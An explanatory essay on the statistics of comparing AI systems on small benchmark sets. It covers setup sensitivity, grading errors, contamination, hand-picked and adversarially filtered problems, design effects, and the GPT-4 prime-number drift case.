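Davis and Aaronson believed that the Wolfram Alpha plug-in helped GPT-4. Wang, Hu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion that summer in *SciBench* (2023), using problems from college textbooks. GPT-4 solved 28% of the problems when its instructions included worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, 36% when it also wrote Python programs for the calculations, and 16% when it wrote the programs in Wolfram's programming language instead.

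The two studies connected GPT-4 to Wolfram's software in different ways. The SciBench researchers used their own instructions to have GPT-4 write complete programs in Wolfram Language, and many of these had syntax errors. The language reserves certain letters, such as E, and doesn't allow underscores in variable names. Davis and Aaronson used the plug-in that OpenAI and Wolfram had built to connect the two systems. It also accepted questions in English, and GPT-4 could read the reply and try again. The problems differed too, so the connection may not explain the whole contrast, but Davis and Aaronson thought it made a substantial difference.

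The test setup also changes the comparison between Python and Wolfram. In SciBench, Python was 20 points ahead of Wolfram, but on Davis and Aaronson's 52 numerical problems, the two systems scored 46% and 43%. Both studies used GPT-4, so "GPT-4 with Wolfram" is too vague to describe what either one tested.

Some of the conflicting results in the 2023 test come from how GPT-4 used its tools. Only one Arbitrary Numerical problem, about compound interest, earned full credit with Wolfram Alpha but not with Code Interpreter. A short program can solve it, but GPT-4 did the calculation itself instead of calling Code Interpreter and made a mistake, so the result isn't evidence that Wolfram's software is better than Python at compound interest. On a sorting problem, GPT-4 called Wolfram Alpha 40 times for the date of the Hundred Years' War, which it knows without any plug-in, then gave up and earned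 nothing. It also failed to answer another sorting problem after relying on Wolfram Alpha. Without these two sorting problems, Code Interpreter's lead on the Calculation-Free group would fall from 3.5 points to about 1.6.

Current systems' scores also depend on their setup. *Benchmarking AI Agents for Hardware Design Automation via MCP Tool Calling* (2026) tried 16 combinations of instructions, tool descriptions and conversation history on each model, then ran the best and worst combinations ten times each. Google's Gemma 4 26B scored 0.97 with the best setup and 0.83 with the worst. Meta's older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 and 0.03. These differences are much larger than the variation between runs. Gemma scores higher whichever setups the tester chooses, but its lead could range from 0.33 to 0.94, and the choice of setups could easily change which of two closely matched models scores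 higher.

Wording can change a score even when no tools are involved. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed benchmark questions in ways that left the correct answers the same, such as paraphrasing them or adding typos, spaces or quotation marks. The most harmful word-level change lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. The most harmful paraphrase lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 5.7 points but Opus's by only 0.4, so the tester's phrasing can affect one system much more than another. A single change altered the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Some of this is run-to-run noise, because *Brittlebench* ran each version only once, and the order counts as changed even if only two models trade places.

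Hardware and settings can also change a score. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that one model's score on the 30-problem exam varied by up to 8 points between clusters with different hardware. Changing the temperature moved some scores by up to 15 points. They recommend giving each model the temperature that suits it best. The tester should find that temperature on other problems, because choosing the one with the best test score would let each system benefit from its luckiest result.

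Any of these choices can favor the system the tester knows better, because people refine their instructions until a familiar system responds well and then give the same instructions to the other system. To check for this, the tester can rerun part of the set on both systems with another reasonable wording or tool setup. If the lead changes more than it does between repeated runs with the same wording and setup, it depends on those choices. Reading the answers will also reveal failed tool calls, which may be easy to fix.

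### Grading errors

In the paired test, changing the rule for partial credit moved Code Interpreter's split from 5–1 to 5–4. Such a rule can favor either system, so a tester who sets it after seeing the answers can, even unintentionally, choose one that makes the expected system win.

Answer keys also contain mistakes. In September 2024, more than a year after the tests, someone noticed that two of Davis's Arbitrary Numerical problems were misworded and that the answer to one of them was wrong. The scores didn't change, because both systems had made much worse mistakes on both problems. But a stronger system might have lost a point for correctly solving the problem with the wrong answer in the key.

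Wrong answer keys tend to narrow the gap between two systems, since the better system has more correct answers that can be marked wrong. The effect is greatest near a perfect score. If three keys out of 30 are wrong, a system that solves all 30 problems scores 27, the same as one that solves only the 27 problems with correct keys. The weaker system can also gain a point by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the key.

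Sometimes a system's answer is better than that of the problem's author. On a problem about radioactive decay, GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha accounted for something important that Davis had overlooked. It also made a mistake, but Davis and Aaronson gave it full credit. A grader who only compared the final number with the key could have marked it wrong. Automatic grading avoids favoritism, but it can still make errors. Zhou and colleagues used the official judge of the website that published their programming problems. They note that a faulty program might pass its hidden tests, and that the same program might exceed the time limit on one submission but not on another.

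An ambiguous problem favors the system that interprets it as the author did. Davis and Aaronson, for instance, had to reword one geometry problem to specify which plane a point lay in. They say they made such changes because of the problems themselves, not because of the results. But they tested Code Interpreter second on Davis's problems, so it may have started with the final wording on more of them. Running both systems again on the final wording would remove this advantage.

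Two kinds of problems are worth rechecking by a grader who doesn't know which system wrote which answer: discordant problems, because they decide the comparison, and problems on which both systems gave the same answer but it differs from the key. In the second case the key may be wrong, but two systems can also share an error, especially if they use the same model. On the coding-theory problem that Davis and Aaronson dropped, both systems gave a well-known lower bound of 56, while the true value is at least 128. Dropping that problem didn't affect the lead, but removing a discordant problem after seeing the answers would have changed it.

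### Contamination

Davis and Aaronson's problems were new in the summer of 2023, and both of their systems used GPT-4, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain the difference between the two. They put the problems, the answers and both systems' output online, so developers can now collect the answers along with the rest of the web, and a system with a search tool could find them during a test.

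Contamination therefore usually favors the newer of two systems. GPT-4 couldn't have learned the published answers before the 2023 test, but o1-preview could have before Davis gave it the same problems in 2024. Nothing shows that such exposure explains o1-preview's large improvement, but the scores alone can't rule it out. Between two systems of the same age, contamination favors the one whose developer collected the relevant pages or trained on more problems like those in the test.

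One check is to compare results on older and newer problems of the same kind. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, did markedly worse on the 2025 edition of the 30-problem exam than on the 2024 edition. The newer exam may have been harder, but models trained on worked solutions kept their improvements more consistently, which suggests that some of the reinforcement-learning gains were specific to the older exam. When two systems are compared, it is a warning sign if one scores much worse on the new problems and the other does not drop nearly as much.

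A tester can also change the numbers in an old problem. One of Davis's problems is to calculate the gravitational force between a gold shell and a copper shell. He published the short program that calculates the answer, so anyone can change the sizes of the shells and run it again. A system that memorized the old answer will fail the new version, but one that memorized the method will still pass. Entirely new problems are better for detecting a memorized method, but they have to be about as difficult as the old ones.

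Small problem sets can reveal only severe contamination. If a system's score falls from 20 to 17 out of 30 on altered versions of the problems, the drop could easily be run-to-run noise. With one attempt per problem and a variance of 0.3 in the score difference within each pair, reliably detecting a drop of 15 percentage points takes about 100 pairs of original and altered problems.

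## What goes wrong when the problems are hand-picked?

The calculations for small sets assume that the problems are a random sample of the target population. More attempts and better grading cannot make a hand-picked set a random sample. Whoever picked the problems may not have defined the target population, may have kept problems because one system failed them, and may have included many near-copies.

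### A sample of what?

Davis and Aaronson write that their problems "reflect the interests and tastes of their authors". The 32 Arbitrary Numerical problems could therefore represent only the problems that Davis might have written in 2023, and no one makes claims about that population.

The topic labels reflect Davis's tastes. Three-dimensional geometry is the main mathematics in 11 of the 32 problems, and probability in another eight. None of the labels include electric circuits or magnetism, which take up much of a first-year physics course.

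Reweighting can correct part of this imbalance. Counting only full credit, Code Interpreter solved five of the 11 geometry problems and Wolfram Alpha solved three. They also solved five and three, respectively, of the other 21 problems. Code Interpreter therefore led by 18 percentage points on geometry and about 10 on the rest. If geometry makes up a tenth of the target population instead of a third, the estimated overall lead falls from 12.5 points to about 10. But no weighting can make up for circuit problems that Davis never wrote. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports the same limit for SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 software problems come from 12 projects. One sampling plan took 40 problems from a single project, and only three projects had enough problems for this. Weighting could not make such a sample represent all 500 problems, because those from the other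 nine projects could not be selected.

More problems by the same author would not help either. Suppose system A is 5 points better than system B at college physics overall, but B is 10 points better on the problems one author writes. If the per-problem difference in their scores has a variance of 0.3, the 95% interval from 30 of these problems extends about 20 points either way and includes A's true advantage about two times in three. With 300 problems, the interval extends only 6 points either way and includes the true advantage 0.3% of the time. B will usually have a statistically significant lead on the larger test, even though A is better overall.

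Whoever writes the problems can favor one system without meaning to, even through a detail like the size of the numbers. The benchmark GSM-Symbolic turns grade-school word problems into templates and fills them with new numbers. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* examined one template about toys, where the new numbers were larger than those in the original problem. It estimated the effect by measuring how well two small models add numbers of different lengths. Compared with more realistic numbers, the larger ones would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of doing all the arithmetic correctly from 87% to 82%, but Llama-3-8B's only from 99.0% to 98.2%.

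Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that experts who write test problems tend to focus, intentionally or not, on what their field already studies. They consider the resulting sets useful for diagnosing particular weaknesses but not for measuring a broad ability. Questions from a product's real users are also skewed, because people mostly ask what they think the product can answer.

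A p-value can still support one narrow claim without a target population. If both systems have the same chance of solving each of the 32 problems, and their attempts are independent, then any problem that only one of them solves is equally likely to have been solved by either, however Davis came up with it. A small p-value would therefore be evidence that the systems' chances differ on at least some of these problems, but not that either system is better on problems from anyone else. This argument fails if someone used the systems' answers to choose the problems.

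### Problems chosen because one system failed them

Suppose two equally able systems, A and B, each solve any problem independently with probability 0.5. A tester who wants hard problems tries candidates on A and keeps the first 30 that A fails, which takes about 60 tries. The tester then gives those 30 problems to B. A scores 0 on these, and B is expected to score 15. A split of 15 to 0 has an exact p-value of 2/2¹⁵, or 0.00006, even though the systems are equally able.

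This false result is nearly certain, because B needs only six correct answers for a significant lead and has a greater than 99.9% chance of getting them. McNemar's test assumes that either system could have won each discordant problem, but here only B could, because the tester threw out every problem that A solved.

People may do this without thinking of it as selection, for example when they collect a chatbot's embarrassing mistakes and then try them on a rival. A tester can just as easily introduce the opposite bias by using A to check the answer key and dropping every problem on which A disagrees with it. A would then score 30 out of 30 and B about 15. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) similarly kept only the generated problems that GPT-5 could solve, and acknowledges that they probably favor GPT-5's model family. The problems were meant for training,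 where this bias matters less than in a benchmark.

### How much of the bias does a rerun reveal?

Some of A's 30 failures may have been bad luck, so running A again can expose part of the bias. If A has an even chance on every problem, it will solve about 15 on the second attempt and B's lead will disappear. But if A always solves one half of all problems and never the other, it will score 0 again.

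Most systems fall between these extremes. Let *p̄* be A's success rate over all problems, *R* its run-to-run variance and *D* its problem-sampling variance, as in Wang's formula. If A reruns problems it has failed once, its average chance of success is *R*/(1 − *p̄*), which equals *p̄* × *R*/(*D* + *R*) because *D* + *R* = *p̄*(1 − *p̄*). A rerun therefore reveals a fraction *R*/(*D* + *R*) of the bias in A's score. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, about 80% of the programming problems had the same result on all five attempts, so a rerun would have revealed less than half of the bias.

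The false lead is also smaller if the two systems tend to fail the same problems, because A's failures are then hard for B too. If *r* is the correlation between their results, B's expected score is 15(1 − *r*):

| Correlation | B's expected score out of 30 | A typical split | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 to 0 | 0.00006 |
| 0.3 | 10.5 | 10 to 0 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 7 to 0 | 0.016 |
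| 0.7 | 4.5 | 4 to 0 | 0.125 |

Anthropic found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models, so the false lead would often still be significant. The same formula gives A's score on a rerun if *r* is the correlation between A's own two attempts. If that correlation is 0.8 and the correlation with B is 0.5, A will solve about 3 problems on the rerun, compared with B's 7.5. B still has a false lead of 4.5 problems, which further reruns of A will not remove.

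When models fail the same question, they often choose the same wrong answer, though this doesn't show that they tend to fail the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choices would match a third of the time. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

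Even so, a tester who can choose the rival will usually find one that gets a given question right. The best model in the Colombian test answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, and for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right. About five in six of the questions that the best model missed were therefore answered correctly by at least one other model.

### What happens to rankings when researchers filter by failure?

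Some well-known test sets are adversarial, meaning that their makers kept problems because models failed them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, excludes any question that leading models could already answer. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the models and went on to human reviewers. The first eight models in the published results scored between 2.7% and 13.4%. Phan and colleagues call the low scores "partially by design". They attribute the nonzero scores to noise in the models' answers and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

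In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how such filtering affects rankings. They used 18 models and four collections of language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. For each model, a program called AFLite trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representations of the questions. It removed the questions that the classifiers could reliably answer, and repeated this until it was removing few more. The researchers then tested all 18 models on each filtered set.

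Filtering with a stronger model generally made the test harder for every model. On one collection, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest. The ranking also depended on the filtering model. Except for the weakest models, which had no room to fall, a model typically dropped several places on a test filtered with its own pretrained version, and none rose. Many scores ended up close together near chance level, so noise may explain part of the reshuffling, but it doesn't explain why filtering models only fell, since noise would have moved some of them up.

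Phang and colleagues also found that the filtered tests contained more questions on which human annotators disagreed. A tester who collects a system's failures will similarly collect errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong on 3% of problems, and a system solves 90% of the others but never matches the key where it is wrong, about a quarter of the system's apparent failures are errors in the key.

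People can also write problems to fool a particular model. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), annotators wrote sentence pairs that the model would misclassify but another person would classify correctly. The annotators were very good at finding weaknesses, and the researchers hoped that the set would also challenge future models. When Phang and colleagues tested the set, most models scored at chance in the last two of its three rounds, and the model targeted in those rounds scored well below chance. Phang and colleagues had few human-written sets to study, so they drew weaker conclusions about this method than about automatic filtering.

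The problem persists with newer models. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, took 11,990 questions from Ukraine's examination for judges and showed models only the four answer options, without the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 still picked the right option 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Ovcharov then removed the items that Haiku got right in at least five of eight trials with the options in random order. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20% and GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%, again without seeing the questions. Selection explains why Haiku now scores below chance, since the filter removed many of the items it could get right. Selection may not explain the whole gap, because GPT-5.6 may also be better at recognizing a plausible legal statement.

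Filtering questions with several models spreads the disadvantage among them, but it still favors any model that wasn't used as a filter. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, gave 2,200 generated questions to four models and used the 1,013 that at most two of them solved as its main pool for manual review. The four models therefore could not average more than 50% on this pool, while a fifth model could have scored up to 100%. The four actually averaged 36%.

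Selection need not change a ranking if it treats all the systems alike. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) tested models with questions designed to bring out social bias. The ranking barely changed when the researchers varied the cutoff for including a question. One of their checks kept a question if any model exceeded the cutoff, so no single model determined the set. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) recommends dropping questions that every model answers correctly. This is also harmless in a paired comparison, because both systems get those questions right.

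Bowman and Dahl object that a test filtered against one model rewards a new system for making different errors, even if it makes just as many. They note that any imperfect system would score zero on a test made only of its own errors. As an occasional supplement to ordinary benchmarks, they suggest contests that compare how hard it is to find valid problems that each system gets wrong. For the equally able systems A and B, finding 30 failures takes about 60 tries with either one. This comparison would correctly show a tie, because it counts the successes that the tester left off the score sheet.

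### Choosing what to report

Even a fair test becomes biased if the tester decides afterwards which results to publish. Suppose A and B each win ten of 20 discordant problems. If the tester then drops eight of B's wins because those problems seem unfair, the split becomes ten to two, with a p-value of 0.039. Each removal may have a plausible reason, but the tester did not look for similar faults in the problems A won.

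*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) shows that hand-picked datasets can make a bad method look good. It tests a deliberately bad way to compare time series, which throws away the first quarter of each one. Tests on the whole archive confirmed that this was a bad idea, but the method beat the standard one on all 20 datasets that the researchers picked afterwards. A reader who saw only those 20 could not tell whether someone had picked them before or after seeing the results. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) found that the choice of datasets could distort a method's apparent performance even as the number of reported datasets grew.

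Evaluators also typically choose the competing systems and usually rerun them themselves, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). A tester who compares every pair among ten equally good systems makes 45 comparisons and may well find a statistically significant lead by luck. The Bonferroni correction, one of several that Kotawala discusses, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which here lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0011. A system that never loses to its rival then needs at least 11 wins for a significant lead, instead of six.

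A developer can also choose among versions of its own system. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers, let some developers test several variants privately and retract scores they didn't want to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested there before releasing Llama 4. On a small problem set, choosing the best of 27 variants can raise the score considerably by chance. If 27 equally good variants each took a different set of 30 problems and solved half of them on average, the best score would be about 68%.

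Hand-picking can mislead without anyone being dishonest. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tried many different instructions on embedding models, which convert text into numbers that a computer can compare. Most models' published scores were higher than their median scores across these instructions. The developers may simply have reported results for whichever instruction worked best during development.

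It is unclear how much selective reporting affects comparisons between leading models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' capabilities separately from nine benchmarks that AI companies had optimized for and from ten others. Comparing the two sets of estimates gave no statistically significant evidence of optimization or strategic reporting, but with so few benchmarks, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

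### Near-copies count for less

The 53 Calculation-Free problems come from only six *problem families*, groups of problems built on one template or solvable by one method. Davis and Aaronson included several problems of each type because a system could guess the answer to any one of them. The scores by family are:

| Family | Problems | Wolfram Alpha | Code Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an observer on the moon sees in an eclipse | 8 | 2 | 3 |
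| Whether two people near the same water can live a given distance apart | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Distances between points on rivers | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Clockwise order of cities | 12 | 5 | 9 |
| Sorting | 7 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Possible satellite orbits | 14 | 10 | 9 |

A system that can picture an eclipse from the moon will probably solve most of the eight eclipse problems, and one that can't will probably fail most of them. The eighth problem therefore adds less information than a problem on a new subject would. Let *m* be the number of problems in each family and *ρ* the correlation between results on two problems from the same family. The variance of the score is then larger than for independent problems by a factor called the *design effect*:

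design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Dividing the number of problems by the design effect gives the number of independent problems that would carry the same information. The families here average 53/6, or about 8.8, problems. With an assumed *ρ* of 0.5, the design effect is about 4.9, so the 53 problems carry about as much information as 11 independent ones.

The true value of *ρ* may be lower. For the five families with right-or-wrong answers, a standard estimate from the score sheet gives about 0.16 for Wolfram Alpha and 0.02 for Code Interpreter. At those values, the 53 problems would be about as informative as 24 independent problems for Wolfram Alpha and 46 for Code Interpreter. But estimates from five families are very rough, and values around 0.5 remain possible for both systems.

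If we treat each family as one data point, we don't need to know *ρ*. Each system leads in three of the six families. Code Interpreter's average lead per family is 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 18 points behind to 27 points ahead. This interval applies to claims about other families of calculation-free problems. The evidence would be stronger for a claim about more problems from the same six families, because chance in the choice of families would no longer add uncertainty.

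Qiu measured how much families can matter. A small mathematics model answered each GSM-Symbolic problem 64 times. From these results, Qiu repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems, keeping the mix of difficulty the same but varying the number of templates. Each row below is based on 1,000 draws. The last column is for the usual 95% interval, which treats all 100 problems as independent.

| Templates | Problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | How often the 95% interval contained the true score |
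|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row because its formula doesn't account for templates. With ten templates, two tests of the same model could easily differ by 10 points. This model's results on problems from the same template were strongly correlated, with a *ρ* of about 0.74. The basic formula gives a standard deviation 2.8 times as large for ten templates as for 100. The measured ratio was about 3.5, because 100 different templates were a large share of the 250 available, which made those scores unusually stable.

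Families matter much less when their problems have less in common. Across 129 systems tested on SWE-bench Verified, differences between software projects accounted for a median of only 3.4% of the variance. A set of 40 problems, 20 from each of two projects, was about as informative as 26 problems drawn at random from the whole collection.

A paired comparison cancels out the difficulty that a family of related problems poses for both systems, but not one system's particular strength in that family. To allow for this, Kotawala grouped MMLU-Pro's questions into their 14 subjects. With that grouping, the benchmark was too small to separate six of the nine neighboring pairs in the top ten, up from four without it.

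Writing more problems for the same families soon stops helping. A set with *k* families counts as at most *k*/*ρ* independent problems, which is 12 for six families at a *ρ* of 0.5. If Davis had doubled every family, the 53 additional problems would have raised the effective number only from 10.8 to 11.4.

It is also hard to estimate a small set's *ρ* from the set itself. One common method resamples whole families to estimate the uncertainty, but with ten templates its 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. When all 40 software problems came from one project, the intervals never contained the true score, because there were no other projects to resample. Qiu raised coverage for single attempts to between 93% and 98% by estimating *ρ* from other data and widening the usual interval by the square root of the design effect. The other data must contain different families.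 According to ICLR Blogposts, scores on 50 versions of GSM-Symbolic, all built from the same 100 templates, varied less than scores on independent questions would, probably because the templates never changed. The spread between versions is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do on new templates.

### Does it help to write the problems first?

Davis and Aaronson wrote their problem set before testing anything, which is its best defense. They could not have selected problems that one system had already failed, so their results cannot be an artifact like the 15 to 0 split. They also published everything, which leaves little room for selective reporting.

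A weaker bias is still possible, because they wrote the problems to test Wolfram Alpha and their expectations about it may have influenced what they wrote. There is no evidence showing which system this would have helped.

Writing the problems first, however, does not create a target population or make the 14 satellite problems independent. A defender could reply that large benchmarks rarely have a well-defined population either, and Bowman and Dahl say there is no general way to prove that a benchmark measures the ability it is meant to. This is a good reason to be cautious about large benchmarks too, but when a set has many authors, someone can check how much a system's score depends on who wrote the questions. Phan and colleagues had nearly 1,000 contributors, so results could be compared across them.

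Problems by the same author also form a family. If the results on any two of an author's problems had a correlation of only 0.05, no number of that author's problems could give more information than 20 problems by 20 different people. Code Interpreter led on Davis's problems and Wolfram Alpha led on Aaronson's, but with only two authors, we cannot tell whether the reversal came from their tastes or from chance. Davis's 85 problems alone cannot show how much the result would change on a third author's problems.

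## If one system solves every problem and the other none, is the first better in general?

Davis and Aaronson thought that even complete success by one system and complete failure by the other would not justify a general ranking. Suppose system A solves all 30 problems in a set and system B solves none. If the two were equally good at such problems, a split this lopsided would occur about twice in a billion comparisons (exact p = 2/2³⁰). The result is therefore strong evidence that A is better at such problems, but "in general" also covers many kinds of problem that are not in the set.

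### What a perfect score leaves open

If A solves all 30 problems, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 88.4% to 100%, so A could still fail about one problem in nine. The lower limit is 88.4% because a system with that success rate has a 2.5% chance (0.884³⁰) of solving 30 independent problems in a row. A system that fails one problem in 20 has a 21% chance of a perfect score. If B solves none of the 30, its success rate is at most 11.6% by the same calculation.

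A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/*n*. The limit is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 30 problems this gives 10%, a little lower than 11.6% because the rule puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), for surgeons who reported series of operations without a death. By this rule, it takes about 300 successes in a row to show that a system fails less than 1% of the time.

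Both calculations assume that the problems are independent random draws from the target population, and hand-picked problems are not. Near-copies weaken the result further. If the 30 problems come from six families, and a system always solves either all of a family or none of it, A has passed only six independent tests. Its failure rate could then be as high as 46%. The scores can't show whether this is so, because estimating the correlation within families requires variation in the results, and a perfect score has none.

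Earlier evidence also matters more when there are no failures. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for medical imaging that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the risk, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. The paper assumes instead that the new agent was probably about as safe as the old one, and gets an upper limit of 0.11%. Earlier evidence can also make a perfect score less impressive. If A failed five of 100 similar problems last month, 30 new successes lower its estimated failure rate only from 5% to 3.8% (5/130).

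### Winning one kind of problem and losing the average

A claim that A is better in general compares two weighted averages. Let *wₖ* be the share of the target population that consists of problems of kind *k*, and let *aₖ* and *bₖ* be the two systems' success rates on that kind. A is better in general if the sum of *wₖ*(*aₖ* − *bₖ*) over all kinds is positive. Here is a population in which it isn't:

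| Kind of problem | Share of population | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Mechanics | 40% | 45% | 75% |
| Circuits | 40% | 35% | 65% |
| All | 100% | 52% | 56% |

A tester who wrote 30 geometry problems would see A solve all 30 and B solve none, although B is 4 points better overall. If geometry made up more than 23% of the population, A would be better overall. The 30 results don't show how the systems perform on the other two kinds of problem or how much geometry should count. Two users with different mixes of problems could correctly reach different conclusions about which system is better for their work.

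Weighting the groups of problems differently could also change which system leads in the 2023 test, even if the small leads were not due to chance. Code Interpreter led by about 5 and 7 percentage points on Davis's two groups, and Wolfram Alpha led by 2.5 points on Aaronson's. If Davis's two groups count equally, Wolfram Alpha leads overall once Aaronson's kind of problem makes up more than about 71% of the total.

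Some systems are as lopsided as A. The research group Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaGo in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game go and useless for anything else, so 30 go problems would have shown it far ahead of almost any other program.

The same system can solve every problem in one set and none in another. In a set of slides, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) report that GPT-4 solved all of a benchmark's coding problems from before 5 September 2021 and none of the later ones. They take this as evidence that it had memorized the older answers. Someone who tested GPT-4 only on the older problems would have reached the opposite conclusion from someone who tested it only on the newer ones.

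### The prime numbers

The best-known case of a near-perfect score against a near-zero one used a large problem set, so a small sample can't explain the gap. In July 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime, with instructions to think step by step. The March version got 97.6% right and the June version 2.4%, each with a standard error of only 0.7 points. GPT-3.5, an older model, improved from 7.4% to 86.8%. In Fortune, *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem ...* (Confino, 2023) reported GPT-4's fall as 98% to 2%.

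All 500 numbers were prime, so a program would have scored 100% on this test by calling every number prime and zero by calling every number composite. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor tried the same models on 500 composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, each the product of two primes. They left out numbers with a factor below 30 so that the models couldn't identify a composite from its last digit, for example. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of these numbers prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. The pattern was reversed for GPT-3.5.

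Reading the answers supported this explanation. For the number 19,997, the March version listed the primes it needed to try as divisors and then declared that none of them worked, without doing any of the divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four models were equally bad at the task and that only their default answers had changed. Which default scores better depends entirely on the numbers in the test:

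| Numbers in the test | Always answers "prime" | Always answers "composite" |
|---|---|---|
| Only primes | 100% | 0% |
| Half primes, half composites | 50% | 50% |
| Random whole numbers from 1,000 to 20,000 | 11% | 89% |

But the default answer doesn't explain everything. Chen and colleagues revised their paper in August and added composite numbers. On the mixed set, GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. A model that always said "prime" would have scored about 50%, so the March version must have recognized many of the composites. If it still got 97.6% of the primes right, it got about 70% of the composites right. This conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's result, probably because they had removed the composites with small factors, which are the easiest to recognize.

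The June version had also mostly stopped writing out its reasoning. Its answers to the original prime questions averaged 4 characters, compared with 821 in March. The revised paper included a second task, counting "happy numbers", which reach 1 when you repeatedly replace the number with the sum of its squared digits. With the instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without it, the March version scored 27% and the June version 32%. GPT-4 with that instruction had become a worse system for this task, but this doesn't show that the model itself had lost an ability, since a different instruction might have brought the reasoning back.

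In the same paper, Chen and colleagues gave the March and June versions 50 easy programming problems and submitted the answers unedited to a website's automatic judge. The judge passed 52% of the March version's answers and 10% of the June version's. But the June version had put formatting marks around its programs, and the judge couldn't run them with the marks included. When the researchers removed the extra text, the March version still passed 52% and the June version passed 70%. The instructions had asked for code only, so the unedited scores are relevant to someone whose software runs the output directly, but they are misleading about which version was better at programming.

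A clean sweep is a reason to look for a single cause that affects every problem. Suppose A has a 90% chance of solving each problem and B has a 10% chance, all independently. The chance that A succeeds and B fails is then 81% on each problem, and the chance of this happening on all 30 problems in a set is 0.81³⁰, or about one in 550. Since even systems this far apart would rarely produce a 30 to 0 split, either the gap is larger still or something affects all 30 problems, such as a shared trick, a default answer, a rejected format or a tool that B couldn't reach. Reading a few of B's answers will often show which. For yes-or-no questions, the tester should also include problems with the opposite answer.

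### Two perfect scores and two zeros

A problem set can also hide a large difference. If both systems solve every problem, the test has a *ceiling effect*, and if both solve none, it has a *floor effect*. Either way, there are no problems that only one system solves, so a paired test can't detect a difference.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, by fitting an S-shaped logistic curve to the scores on each benchmark. In a simple version of such a curve, a system of capability *C* solves a problem of difficulty *D* with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*C* − *D*)). Let A's capability be 1 and B's −1, and give both systems 30 problems of equal difficulty:

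| Difficulty of the problems | A's success rate | B's success rate | Chance that the scores are identical and extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (very easy) | 99.8% | 98.2% | 54% (both perfect) |
| 0 | 73% | 27% | almost none |
| 5 (very hard) | 1.8% | 0.2% | 54% (both zero) |

The gap in capability is the same in every row, but the expected gap in scores is 46 points in the middle row and less than 2 points in the others. Ceilings are common even among published benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Akhtar and colleagues found nearly half of 60 benchmarks to be saturated, meaning they had largely stopped distinguishing the best models.

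The opposite distortion makes a small difference look large. Epoch AI notes that on a benchmark with a steep curve, a little extra capability raises the score a lot. Thirty handwritten problems that all depend on one trick have a very steep curve, because a system that can just manage the trick solves them all and one that just misses it solves none. On the curve above, success rates of 98% and 2% require a capability gap of 7.8 units. On a curve ten times as steep, a gap of 0.78 is enough, though the split is 30 to 0 in both cases.

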